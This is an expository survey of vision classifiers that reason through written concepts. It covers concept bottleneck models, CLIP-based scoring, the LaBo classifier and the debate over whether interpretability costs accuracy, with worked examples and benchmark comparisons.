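# Language as an explicit representation in vision models: evaluation, control, verification and the cost in accuracy

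## What does it mean for a vision model to work through words?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as the species of a bird or the severity of arthritis in a knee. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which turn the picture into a long list of numbers and then turn those numbers into a label. Nobody can say what most of the numbers stand for. One line of research builds classifiers that use language as an intermediate step. These models first turn the picture into words, or into scores for written descriptions such as "curved beak", and then choose the label from those words or scores alone. Researchers hope that people will find such models easier to check and correct, but a long-standing concern is that they recognize images less accurately.

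Yatskar's *Research Statement* contrasts language as an "explicit representation" with the representations that deep networks build implicitly. An *implicit representation* here is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a network computes from an image and whose entries have no assigned meaning. An *explicit language representation* is an intermediate stage of a model that consists of words, or of scores attached to words, and the prediction must pass through this stage.

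### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, takes in 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, using weights set during training, and passes the results to the next layer. Near the end, the network produces the *feature vector*, *h*, with 2,048 entries. It then computes one total per label, *Wh + b*, where *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a list of constants. The softmax function turns these totals into probabilities, and the network outputs the label with the highest probability.

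Training adjusts the weights so that the right label gets a higher probability. It does not push any single entry of *h* to match something a person would name. For any invertible matrix *R*, replacing *h* with *Rh* and *W* with *WR*⁻¹ leaves every prediction unchanged, because *WR*⁻¹*Rh* = *Wh*, but it may change every entry of the vector. If entry 403 tracked red beaks before the replacement, it may not do so afterwards.

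So the problem is mainly the form of the information rather than its absence. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this by printing the raw bytes of a photograph of a lion next to the photograph. The bytes hold at least as much information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

Researchers can partly decode a feature vector after training, so it is not entirely unreadable. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-express a vector as a combination of a few active components out of many. A language model that accepts images then proposes a name for each component. These names are not in the vector itself, so someone has to check whether they fit.

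Alain and Bengio look inside a network with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on the features of a network whose weights are frozen. For the features *h*ₖ of layer *k*, the probe computes softmax(*Wh*ₖ + *b*), and training changes only *W* and *b*. They compare probes to thermometers because a probe measures a layer without influencing it. They tested probes on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the validation images wrong, and a probe on the last block of layers got 31% wrong.

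In research on explicit models, the linear probe is also the usual black-box baseline. Researchers fit a linear probe to the features of a frozen image encoder, build the explicit model on the same encoder, and compare the two accuracies. The probe counts as a black box, despite its simple formula, because its inputs are not readable, so a person learns nothing from a weight of 1.7 on entry 403. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) call a model *functionally* interpretable if a person can follow the step from the intermediate stage to the label, and *representation* interpretable if the label depends only on units that themselves mean something to a person. A linear probe on a feature vector is functionally interpretable but not representation interpretable.

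The linear probe is also a fairly modest baseline. Fine-tuning the whole network for the task beats it on most image datasets, so an explicit model that matches a linear probe may still be less accurate than the best black box someone could train.

### Scoring a sentence against an image

To work through words, a model needs a way to connect words to pixels. The most common one here is CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Its two networks are an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called *embeddings*. Within each batch of 32,768 pairs, training pushes the embeddings of each true pair together and those of all mismatched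 pairs apart.

After training, a single operation compares any image with any sentence. Scale both embeddings to length 1, call them *u* and *v*, and take their dot product:

*s*(image, sentence) = *u · v* = *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ

For vectors of length 1, this score equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To classify an image, one writes a sentence such as "A photo of a cardinal." for each candidate label and picks the sentence with the highest score. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way without using any of its 1.28 million labeled training images.

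The sentences can describe attributes as well as name classes. For "a bird with a red beak", the same dot product gives a *concept score*, which measures how strongly the written attribute applies to the image. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) builds its classifier, LaBo, on these scores.

A CLIP score measures how well a sentence and an image go together, based on text found next to images on the web, not the probability that the sentence is true. CLIP also did poorly when Radford and colleagues tested it on counting objects in synthetic scenes and judging the distance to the nearest car, so its scores are probably unreliable for sentences about number or distance.

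### The concept bottleneck model

The basic design for putting written attributes between image and label comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The idea was older, as they acknowledge, but they gave it a general form for neural networks. A *concept bottleneck model* makes its prediction in two steps:

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

Here *x* is the image. *g* maps it to *k* concept scores, one for each attribute on a list, and *f*, the *label predictor*, maps those scores to a label. "Bottleneck" means that *f* receives only the scores. If image features can also affect the label by another route, the model has a *side channel*, and the scores no longer account for the whole prediction.

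Koh and colleagues tried the design on two tasks. One was to name the species in 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 attributes such as wing color and beak shape as the concepts. The other was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical variables that radiologists themselves use, among them bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. In both cases people had annotated the training images with the concepts as well as the labels. That allows several orders of training. One can train *f* on the human annotations and *g* separately, or train *g* first and then fit *f* to its output, or train both together by minimizing

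label error + *λ* × concept error

where *λ* sets how much the concepts count. At *λ* = 0 the concept term disappears, and what remains is an ordinary network with a narrow layer in the middle.

Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that a model has to choose between two red birds, a northern cardinal and a vermilion flycatcher. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) mentions a red beak and a black face as marks of the cardinal, and black wings as a mark that distinguishes the flycatcher from it. The model scores each of these three concepts from 0 to 1, and *f* is a weighted sum of the scores.

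| Concept | Score from *g* | Cardinal: weight | Cardinal: score × weight | Flycatcher: weight | Flycatcher: score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red beak | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | −2 | −1.8 |
| black face | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| black wings | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | | | **3.9** | | **−0.4** |

The cardinal wins by 4.3 points, which the softmax turns into a probability of about 99%. Anyone can see that the beak contributes 4.5 points to this lead, the face adds 0.8, and the wings subtract 1.0. They can also work out that if the beak score were 0, the totals would be 1.2 for the cardinal and 1.4 for the flycatcher, so the label would flip. With the other two scores fixed, it flips at any beak score below 0.04. A birdwatcher could object to one of the weights without looking at any photographs. If the label is wrong, a person can find out whether the cause was a score,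 a weight, or the lack of an attribute that would have told the two birds apart.

The table does not show how *g* arrived at the 0.9. The function *g* is a neural network with an implicit representation, and its score for "red beak" might depend on the beak, the red plumage around it, or the kind of branch that cardinals tend to sit on. Koh and colleagues say that editing the scores makes sense only to the extent that the predicted concepts match the true ones, which they estimate by measuring concept accuracy on held-out images. Even that check can mislead when the held-out images share the quirks of the training set. So the design makes half of the computation readable, and how far a reader can trust that half depends on how well the scores track the concepts they name.

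How easily a person can read the step from concepts to label also depends on the choice of *f*. For birds, Koh and colleagues used a linear label predictor, which yields a table like the one above, with 112 concepts as rows and 200 species as columns. For knees, they used a small three-layer neural network. A radiologist could still read the ten concept scores and change them to see how the grade changes, but there was no single weight per concept to inspect.

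### A list of scores, or a text

An explicit language representation can take two forms, scores on a list of concepts or free text. With free text, one model describes the image in sentences and another predicts the label from them. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir et al., 2026) uses a frozen multimodal model (a language model that accepts images) to write several captions for each image. A program then removes the class names from the captions, and a text classifier chooses a label from the remaining text alone.

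With a list, someone has to decide beforehand which attributes to include, and a distinguishing mark that is left out can affect the label only by distorting the scores of the listed attributes. A caption can mention anything, including marks nobody anticipated. But the scores in a list can be combined in a weighted sum, whereas a caption has to be interpreted by another neural network. A person using Cagliyan and colleagues' system can therefore see every word on which the label depends without knowing which words mattered. Cagliyan and colleagues find this out afterwards by erasing phrases from a caption and recording how far the total for the label drops.

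A system can generate text at an intermediate step without that text being a bottleneck. Cagliyan and colleagues point to an earlier design that generates an explanation of the image, then passes both the explanation and the image features to the classifier. Such a classifier could be just as accurate without using the explanation.

### Explanations added afterwards

Many systems produce words about an image without working through them. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) trains a network that takes a photograph of a bird and the species a classifier has already predicted, and writes a sentence saying, for example, that the bird is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye. The paper calls such a sentence a "justification", which shows how the visible evidence fits the label, as opposed to an "introspection",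 which would describe how the classifier arrived at the label.

Two years later, in the paper on cardinals and flycatchers, Hendricks and colleagues addressed a weakness of these sentences. If most birds of a species have some attribute, the generator can learn to mention it whether or not the photograph shows it. They added a model that checks each phrase against a region of the image. This makes the sentence more faithful to the image, but no more faithful to how the classifier reached its label. Deleting "red eye" doesn't change the label "western grebe", because the classifier assigned it before the sentence was generated. In the bird table, by contrast, deleting the beak score changes the label.

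Explanations that use no words can have the same gap. A saliency map is a heat map over the image that marks the pixels to which the prediction is supposed to be sensitive. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. Two popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, produced practically the same maps even after the network had lost what it had learned. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, so those methods passed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) replies that some of these failures may come from the tasks in the test rather than from the methods. The dispute is about which methods to reject, and it gives no reason to trust a map just because it looks sensible.

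A linear probe trained on the feature vectors of an ordinary classifier may predict "red beak" well, but this shows only that the information can be decoded, which leaves open whether the classifier uses it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models. Koh and colleagues add that even a good probe gives no clear way to change that one concept inside the network and see how the prediction changes. In their bird experiment, the probes also predicted the concepts less accurately, with an average error of 9% against 3% for the bottleneck models.

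Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the general case against explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the original everywhere could replace it, so any explanation worth having must be wrong somewhere. This conclusion seems hasty, because an account can be incomplete without being false, and people often rely on approximate accounts of complicated systems. Rudin's stronger argument is that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs almost perfectly and still rely on different features. The example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in the fit, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend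 on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history, and agreement between the two models' outputs, however close, could not show who is right.

Many current vision-language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, as a model with a language bottleneck would. But the image features usually remain available while the model produces its answer, so the answer need not depend on the reasoning. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) documents correct answers that follow reasoning the image does not support, as well as wrong answers that follow reasoning consistent with the image.

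Unlike built-in designs, explanations added afterwards can be applied to networks that already exist. Cagliyan and colleagues concede that their captioning pipeline cannot be attached to another vision model to explain it. A hospital that wants to audit a classifier it has already bought can probe it, map it or fit a simpler model to it, but it would have to commission a different classifier to get a bottleneck.

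## Why are words expected to help people oversee a model, and to cost accuracy?

Yatskar, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, hypothesizes that explicit structure will make evaluation more systematic, give people more control over models, and provide interpretability that people can use for verification. Yatskar says the central difficulty is matching the accuracy of the representations that deep networks build implicitly. Another is that people would mainly want explicit models in high-stakes settings, which are hard for every model.

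High stakes also complicate the research. Few people need to inspect a program that sorts holiday photographs, so success there proves little about oversight. Doctors do have reason to inspect a program that reads x-rays, but if an explicit model does badly on x-rays, the cause may be the difficulty of reading x-rays rather than the model's use of words. *Language Priors for Visual Intelligence* (Yang, 2025), a doctoral thesis that Yatskar supervised, says that vision models still have limited applicability to healthcare and suggests that they lack suitable prior knowledge.

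### What each benefit assumes

None of the three benefits follows just because a model contains words. For evaluation, the reasoning might go like this:

1. The label depends on the image only through the concept scores.
2. People can look at an image and judge whether each concept applies, so every score has a right answer.
3. People can inspect how the label predictor combines the scores.
4. Therefore, testers can count how many of a model's mistakes come from wrong scores, how many from bad weights and how many from missing concepts.

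A single accuracy figure helps people oversee a model much less than words do. Rudin describes how Zech and colleagues found that their neural network for chest x-rays was picking up the word "portable" in the images, which identifies the x-ray equipment and has no medical content. The network could have scored well on similar x-rays because of that word. Rudin thinks nobody could have missed the problem in an interpretable model, but this seems too confident. Zech and colleagues found it without a bottleneck, and a bottleneck's score for "fluid in the lungs" could also depend on the printed word.

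Words are expected to help people control a model by letting them correct what it has got wrong. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who realizes that an apparent bone spur is an artifact of the x-ray. She lowers the bone-spur score, and the predicted arthritis grade changes. This corrects the model only if the artifact affects the grade only through that score, the score measures bone spurs, and the label predictor responds sensibly to the new value. She can also enter only what fits the model's list of concepts, so if she notices a fracture and the list has no concept for fractures, she has nowhere to enter it.

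Verification means showing that a model has some property for every possible input, rather than testing it on a sample. That is very hard for a network that takes in 150,000 pixel values, but for a weighted sum of a few scores it can take one line of algebra. With the invented weights from the cardinal and flycatcher example, the cardinal's lead over the flycatcher is

5 × (red beak) + 1 × (black face) − 5 × (black wings)

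If the black-wings score is 1, the lead is at most 5 × (red beak) − 4, because the black-face score is at most 1. This bound is negative whenever the red-beak score is below 0.8. The model therefore never chooses "cardinal" for any possible photograph with a black-wings score of 1 and a red-beak score below 0.8.

The algebra proves a fact about scores, but the hospital or the birdwatcher wants to know that a real bird with black wings and no red beak never gets the label "cardinal". That conclusion also requires the premise that such birds receive the scores assumed in the proof, and analyzing the weights cannot establish that premise.

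### Four conditions

The three arguments draw on the same assumptions:

- The label depends only on the words.
- Each word tracks what it says.
- The words cover what the task needs.
- There are few enough words to read.

A model can easily display concept scores without its label depending only on them. Koh and colleagues describe a network that predicts concepts and labels side by side from the same features, so editing a concept has no effect on the label. In a model with a side channel, an edit does affect the label, but the image features may still carry the evidence that the person meant to remove.

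*Grounding* usually refers to the requirement that a concept score respond to the visual evidence a person would recognize as that concept. All three arguments fail without it. Testers would blame or clear the wrong attribute, the radiologist would edit something other than bone spurs, and a proof about the scores would not establish anything about birds.

A gap in coverage mostly harms accuracy. It does less damage to oversight, because people can sometimes detect it. If every score for an image is right and the weights look reasonable, but the label is still wrong, the list is probably missing something.

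How many words a person can use to oversee a model depends on what they want to do. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. The bird model's table of 112 concepts by 200 species holds 22,400 weights, too many for anyone to take in. But Rudin also notes that a large model can still give a short explanation for each case, and a birdwatcher who wants to know why one photograph got one label may need only the handful of concepts that contributed most. Verifying the whole model is harder, especially if the label predictor is itself a neural network. A program can try all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no concepts, but 112 concepts have about 5 × 10³³ combinations, which is too many to try.

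So coverage calls for a longer list and readability for a shorter one, which is one source of the worry about accuracy.

### Why a bottleneck can cost accuracy

According to Koh and colleagues, researchers built concept bottlenecks to recognize faces and animals as early as 2009, but neural networks trained directly on the labels soon outperformed them, which left the impression that concept bottlenecks sacrifice accuracy. *Language Guided Concept Bottlenecks for Interpretable and Robust Image Classification*, a talk by Yang from Yatskar's group, still lists worse performance than black boxes and the human effort of writing the concepts as the design's two challenges.

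There is a simple theoretical reason to expect some cost. Any label predictor *f*, combined with the function *g* that computes its concept scores, is also a rule for predicting a label from the image. The best rule for images can therefore be no worse than the best rule for concept scores:

best accuracy from *g*(*X*) ≤ best accuracy from *X*

Information theory has a more general version, the *data processing inequality*. Write *X* for the image, *Y* for the label and *C* = *g*(*X*) for the concept scores. Then

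*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

where *I* is mutual information, the average number of bits that one learns about one quantity by observing another. Processing an image can lose information about its label but cannot create any. The two sides are equal exactly when the concept scores are *sufficient*, meaning that a person who knew the scores would learn nothing more about the label by also seeing the image: *P*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*Y* | *C*). To keep the best possible accuracy, slightly less will do, because the scores only have to settle which label is most likely.

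The inequality also applies to black boxes, since an ordinary network compresses an image into a much shorter feature vector and can lose information in the process. But the network learns whatever features help it predict the label, whereas a concept has to be something that people can say and recognize. Debot and Marra observe that it is often infeasible to write a list of concepts that captures everything the task needs, and conclude that this makes a gap in accuracy inevitable.

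A list needs at least 8 yes-or-no concepts to tell 200 bird species apart. Each species needs its own pattern of answers, and *k* concepts have 2*ᵏ* possible patterns, so 7 concepts give only 128 patterns and 8 give 256. In bits, naming one of 200 equally common species takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.64, and a yes-or-no concept supplies at most 1.

Few concepts supply that much. An attribute that applies to a share *p* of the species supplies at most

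*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits, which is 1 when *p* is a half and only 0.47 when *p* is 10%. Errors reduce the supply as well. If a model gets each answer wrong with probability *ε*, independently of the others, each concept supplies at most 1 − *H*(*ε*) bits. Dividing 7.64 by these amounts and rounding up gives the fewest concepts that could identify the species almost without error:

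| Yes-or-no concepts | Bits per concept, at most | Fewest concepts for 200 species |
|---|---|---|
| each applies to half the species, no errors | 1.00 | 8 |
| each applies to half the species, 5% errors | 0.71 | 11 |
| each applies to half the species, 10% errors | 0.53 | 15 |
| each applies to 10% of the species, no errors | 0.47 | 17 |

These are lower limits for ideally chosen concepts, and a real list would need more. With only 8 concepts and a 5% error rate on each, all the answers would be right about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and there would be almost no unused patterns of answers to reveal a mistake.

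The 112 attributes in the bird experiment are far more than any of these minimums, so whether they separate species that look alike matters more than how many there are. Suppose that 20 of the 200 species form ten pairs whose members have the same answers on every concept. The model would have to guess within each pair, so its accuracy could not exceed 95%, however many photographs it trained on. Adding concepts would raise this limit only if they separated the species within these pairs, and one such concept might be enough to remove it.

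This counting assumes that each concept gives a yes or a no. A concept score is usually a decimal number, which can carry more than one bit, including information about the label that is unrelated to the written words. A model can exceed the limit by using this extra information, but its concept scores are then less grounded in the words.

Even with a sufficient list of concepts, a label predictor that is too simple may lose accuracy. Debot and Marra give the example of a label that is true when exactly one of two concepts holds. The two concepts determine the label, but no weighted sum can reproduce it. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a constant *b*, the sum would have to be positive when either concept holds alone, so *w*₁ + *b* > 0 and *w*₂ + *b* > 0, which add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. It would also have to be zero or less when neither or both hold, so *b* ≤ 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b*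 ≤ 0, which add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0, a contradiction. A small neural network could learn the rule, but it would be harder to read.

### When a restricted model learns better

The information argument is about the best possible rule, but a real model learns from a limited number of images, and part of its error comes from having seen too few. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite and Ben-David, 2020) treats interpretability as a restriction that lets the training procedure choose only from a set of interpretable models. This restriction may exclude the most accurate model, but choosing from a smaller set also reduces the risk of overfitting, so whether interpretability lowers accuracy depends on which effect is larger.

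Koh and colleagues work this out for a simple case. The input has *d* numbers, the *k* concepts are weighted sums of those numbers plus noise, and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise. They compare a bottleneck, which learns the step to the concepts and the step to the label separately, with a standard model that learns the label directly. Let *A* be the variance of the noise in the label and *B* the variance of the noise in the concepts. As the number of training examples grows,

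excess error of the bottleneck ÷ excess error of the standard model ≤ ((*k*/*d*) × *A* + *B*) ÷ (*A* + *B*)

where excess error means error beyond that of the best possible rule. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers, *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.1, the bound is 0.11 ÷ 1.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the label (*B* = 1), the bound rises to about a half.

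The bottleneck does better here because it learns only 10 weights from the noisy labels and the rest from the cleaner concept annotations. Both excess errors shrink toward zero as the amount of data grows, so the advantage matters most when there are few images. The setup also assumes that the label depends on the input only through the concepts, so it shows how large the benefit can be when no accuracy is lost to an incomplete concept list.

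Experiments give the idea some support. On the knee x-rays, a bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data did roughly as well as a standard model trained on all of it. On the birds, the bottleneck trained jointly on concepts and labels was only slightly ahead of the standard model when data were scarce. In Yang's talk, LaBo, the classifier built on CLIP scores, also has its largest advantage with one training image per class, and it falls marginally behind a linear probe when there are plenty of images.

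The knee comparison slightly overstates the bottleneck's advantage, because radiologists had annotated each training image with ten concepts as well as a grade, so using fewer images did not reduce the work proportionally. Koh and colleagues think the exchange may be worthwhile in medicine, where getting a new image can require an invasive procedure, while a doctor already looking at an image can add annotations with fairly little extra effort.

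The theory may also overstate how badly black boxes perform with little data. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) cites theoretical work suggesting that neural networks often do not overfit even when they have more weights than training examples.

### Must there be a trade-off?

One influential statement of the trade-off came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a presentation for potential applicants to DARPA's explainable AI program, charted machine learning methods by prediction accuracy and explainability. Deep learning was near the accurate but opaque end, and decision trees were near the other. The label on the explainability axis included the word "notional". In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence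 Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) wrote that there seemed to be an inherent tension between performance and explainability, because the methods that perform best are often the hardest to explain. The program still funded eleven teams to make models more explainable while keeping their performance high.

Rudin calls the idea that accuracy must be traded for interpretability a myth, and cites DARPA's chart as an example of blind belief in it. The chart isn't based on data, and its axes have no units. Rudin also asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Removing parts of a complex model until it gets worse can always produce an apparent trade-off, but analysts don't work this way on real problems.

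Rudin's own evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful variables. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting the results, finding false assumptions and errors in the data, and processing the data again. Rudin also finds that three rules about age, sex and past offenses predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

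Rudin argues that accurate interpretable models should exist by considering the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. If many different models predict almost equally well, this set is large and so probably includes some simple models, because simple functions can often approximate complicated ones. Finding an accurate interpretable model may still take a lot of computation.

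The argument is weaker for image recognition. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) attributes large Rashomon sets to noise. When outcomes are partly random, as with rearrest or equipment failure, complex models generalize poorly, so analysts turn to simpler ones, many of which do about equally well. Rudin counts computer vision among the non-noisy problems, since a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, and says that very complex neural networks dominate it. Rudin also accepted in the earlier paper that deep learning had brought major gains in vision. The counterexample there was a network that compares parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs and is about as accurate as the black box it was built from. Its explanations are pictures, though, so its accuracy does not show that a list of words would do as well.

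Medical images may be an intermediate case. Radiologists assign the arthritis grades and sometimes disagree, so the labels contain some noise. They also use the ten clinical variables to assign each grade, so these concepts are, almost by definition, nearly sufficient to predict it. Either fact could explain why the bottleneck graded knees so well, but neither would help much in identifying an unfamiliar bird.

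Crook and colleagues base their objection to Rudin mainly on the history of computer vision. Researchers spent decades designing image features by hand, and the results were poor until networks learned their own. Crook and colleagues infer that some domains contain patterns too complex for simple models to learn. This is a good argument against replacing a network with hand-built features. It is weaker against concept bottlenecks, in which a network still learns how to detect a curved beak and only the result has to be expressible in words. Even so, some useful visual distinctions may have no words, or none that anyone thought to put on the list of concepts.

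The disagreement is partly about what people mean by a trade-off. Crook and colleagues define it as the claim that for *some* real-world tasks, better performance necessarily means less explainability. Rudin denies that this happens *in general* and allows that there could be exceptions, but reports never having found one in a high-stakes application. Both could be right. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines the trade-off more precisely, as occurring when none of the accurate models is interpretable. By that definition, whether there is a trade-off can vary by dataset, and also depends on how much accuracy someone is willing to give up and what they count as interpretable.

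Researchers still disagree about whether making a model interpretable makes it less accurate. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats a loss of expressivity, meaning the range of patterns a model can represent, as a fundamental drawback of interpretable models. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls it contentious whether the trade-off exists and summarizes the opposing view that it seldom appears in practice, in large part because there is no objective measure of interpretability. When measured, the drop in performance can be small. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an interpretable model that adds up one curve per input had an AUC (the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.900, against 0.917 for the black-box model.

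One of Rudin's policy proposals would require any organization that introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Measurements would then replace much of the argument about whether interpretability reduces accuracy.

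## Can a list of written concepts match an ordinary classifier?

The best recent models that use written concepts are about as accurate as a linear probe on the same image encoder. Researchers have compared such models with fully trained networks less often, and in those comparisons the concept models are usually a few points less accurate. Koh and colleagues made that comparison in 2020, using concepts supplied by people.

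### Concepts supplied by people

Koh and colleagues fine-tuned Inception-v3, a standard image network, to identify bird species. The ordinary version misclassified 17.5% of the test photographs. The bottleneck version misclassified 24.3% when they trained the concept scores first, without regard to the species, and then fitted the label predictor. It misclassified 19.9% when they trained both parts together, which lets the network adjust its concept scores to help identify the species. The bottleneck therefore raised the error by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, depending on the training method.

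On knee x-rays, the jointly trained bottleneck lost no accuracy compared with the ordinary network. Its root-mean-square error in predicting arthritis grades, which run from 0 to 3, was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for the ordinary network.

The ordinary networks in these comparisons learned only from the labels, while the bottlenecks also learned from the concept annotations. To give both kinds of model the annotations, Koh and colleagues trained a black box that predicts the concepts as well as the label, but does not use its concept predictions to predict the label. Its error was 16.2% on birds and 0.425 on knees. Compared with this black box, the bottleneck's deficit on birds grows to 3.7 percentage points, and its advantage on knees shrinks to 0.007, which is within the variation between training runs.

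The bird annotations were also cleaner than real ones would be. The originals were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If annotators had marked black wings on more than half of the crows, every crow in the dataset was labeled as having black wings. Each species then had one fixed set of annotations, which makes the species easier to predict from them.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) reports similar results for a frozen ResNet-18, a smaller image network. The network by itself named 61.2% of the birds correctly, and a bottleneck trained on the human annotations named 62.9%. Another bottleneck, which needs far fewer annotations, reached 58.8%. The difference of four points between the bottlenecks required 112 answers about every training photograph. Few projects could collect that many, and LaBo tries to avoid the need for them.

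### How LaBo writes and uses its list

In the LaBo classifier, Yang and colleagues replace the human annotators with the language model GPT-3, which writes the concepts, and CLIP, which scores them.

For each class, GPT-3 generates 500 sentences from five prompt templates, such as a request to describe what an axolotl looks like. T5, a smaller language model fine-tuned on examples of such splits, cuts the sentences into short phrases, and a program then deletes any class names. For the eared grebe, a water bird, the list includes "red and black bill". A list can also include facts that no photograph shows, and one of the top concepts for the arctic tern is that it breeds in Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia.

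This leaves hundreds of candidate phrases per class, many of them repetitive or useless for telling classes apart. LaBo keeps up to 50 per class. It looks for the set *C* of phrases, out of all the candidates *S* for the class, that gives the highest value of

*F*(*C*) = *α* × Σ *D*(*c*) + *β* × Σ max *φ*(*s*, *c*)

The first sum runs over the chosen phrases *c* and measures discriminability, or how well each phrase separates classes. The second runs over all the candidates *s* and measures coverage, or how similar each candidate is to the closest chosen phrase *c*. The constants *α* and *β* weight the two sums.

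To compute *D*(*c*), take the average CLIP score between the phrase and the training images of each class. Divide each average by the total over all classes, which gives every class *y* a share *p*(*y*). Then

*D*(*c*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*)

This is the entropy of the shares with its sign reversed, so it is highest when one class has nearly the whole share. Suppose there are four bird species, with invented numbers. "Has feathers" fits them all equally, so each share is 0.25 and *D* is −1.39. "Red beak" has shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so its *D* is −0.94 and LaBo ranks it higher. The formula doesn't require the species with the largest share to be the one for which GPT-3 wrote the phrase, although it usually should be.

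If phrases were chosen for discriminability alone, all fifty could describe the same red beak. Coverage prevents this. The similarity *φ* is the cosine between the CLIP text embeddings of two phrases. Once "red beak" is in the set, adding "bill is bright red" hardly improves the best match for any candidate, whereas "black face" improves several. A function whose gains shrink in this way as the set grows is called *submodular*. Trying every set is impractical, since even 500 candidates allow about 10⁶⁹ sets of 50, so LaBo repeatedly adds whichever phrase raises *F* the most. Yang and colleagues cite a guarantee that, for submodular functions, this greedy procedure comes within a constant factor of the best set.

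The concept scores are CLIP's dot products, so they need no training. With 50 phrases for each of the 200 bird species, each photograph gets 10,000 scores.

A linear layer turns these scores into a label, using one weight for each pair of class and concept. A softmax keeps every weight positive. Unlike the earlier table of invented weights, LaBo therefore can't count black wings against the cardinal, only in favor of other birds.

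Before training, LaBo also sets a higher weight between a class and a phrase if it selected that phrase for that class. The layer therefore starts out favoring "cardinal" for photographs that match the cardinal's phrases.

### LaBo against a linear probe

Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a black box, a linear probe, on 11 datasets. The datasets cover everyday objects, food, aircraft, flowers, birds, human actions, textures, skin tumors and satellite images. Both methods used the same image encoder, a large version of CLIP called ViT-L/14. The table gives mean accuracy across the datasets, in percent.

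| Training images per class | Linear probe | LaBo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.69 | 63.35 | +11.66 |
| 2 | 65.13 | 68.10 | +2.97 |
| 4 | 72.33 | 72.08 | −0.25 |
| 8 | 77.38 | 76.19 | −1.19 |
| 16 | 81.53 | 79.11 | −2.42 |
| All | 87.38 | 85.72 | −1.66 |
| **Mean of the six rows** | **72.57** | **74.09** | **+1.52** |

LaBo's overall lead comes entirely from the top two rows. Without the one-image row, the probe has the higher mean (76.75 against 76.24). With all the data, LaBo makes about 13% more mistakes than the probe (14.28 per hundred images against 12.62).

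The pattern fits the idea that a restricted model learns better from few examples. Given one photograph of each bird species, a probe must learn from that photograph alone which entries of the embedding matter. LaBo starts with phrases about the species and weights that already connect them to it. When Yang and colleagues replaced those starting weights with random ones, accuracy fell most when there were few images. LaBo's formula for selecting phrases also helped more with few images, improving on random selection from GPT-3's candidates by 3.8 points with one image per class and 0.65 points with all the data.

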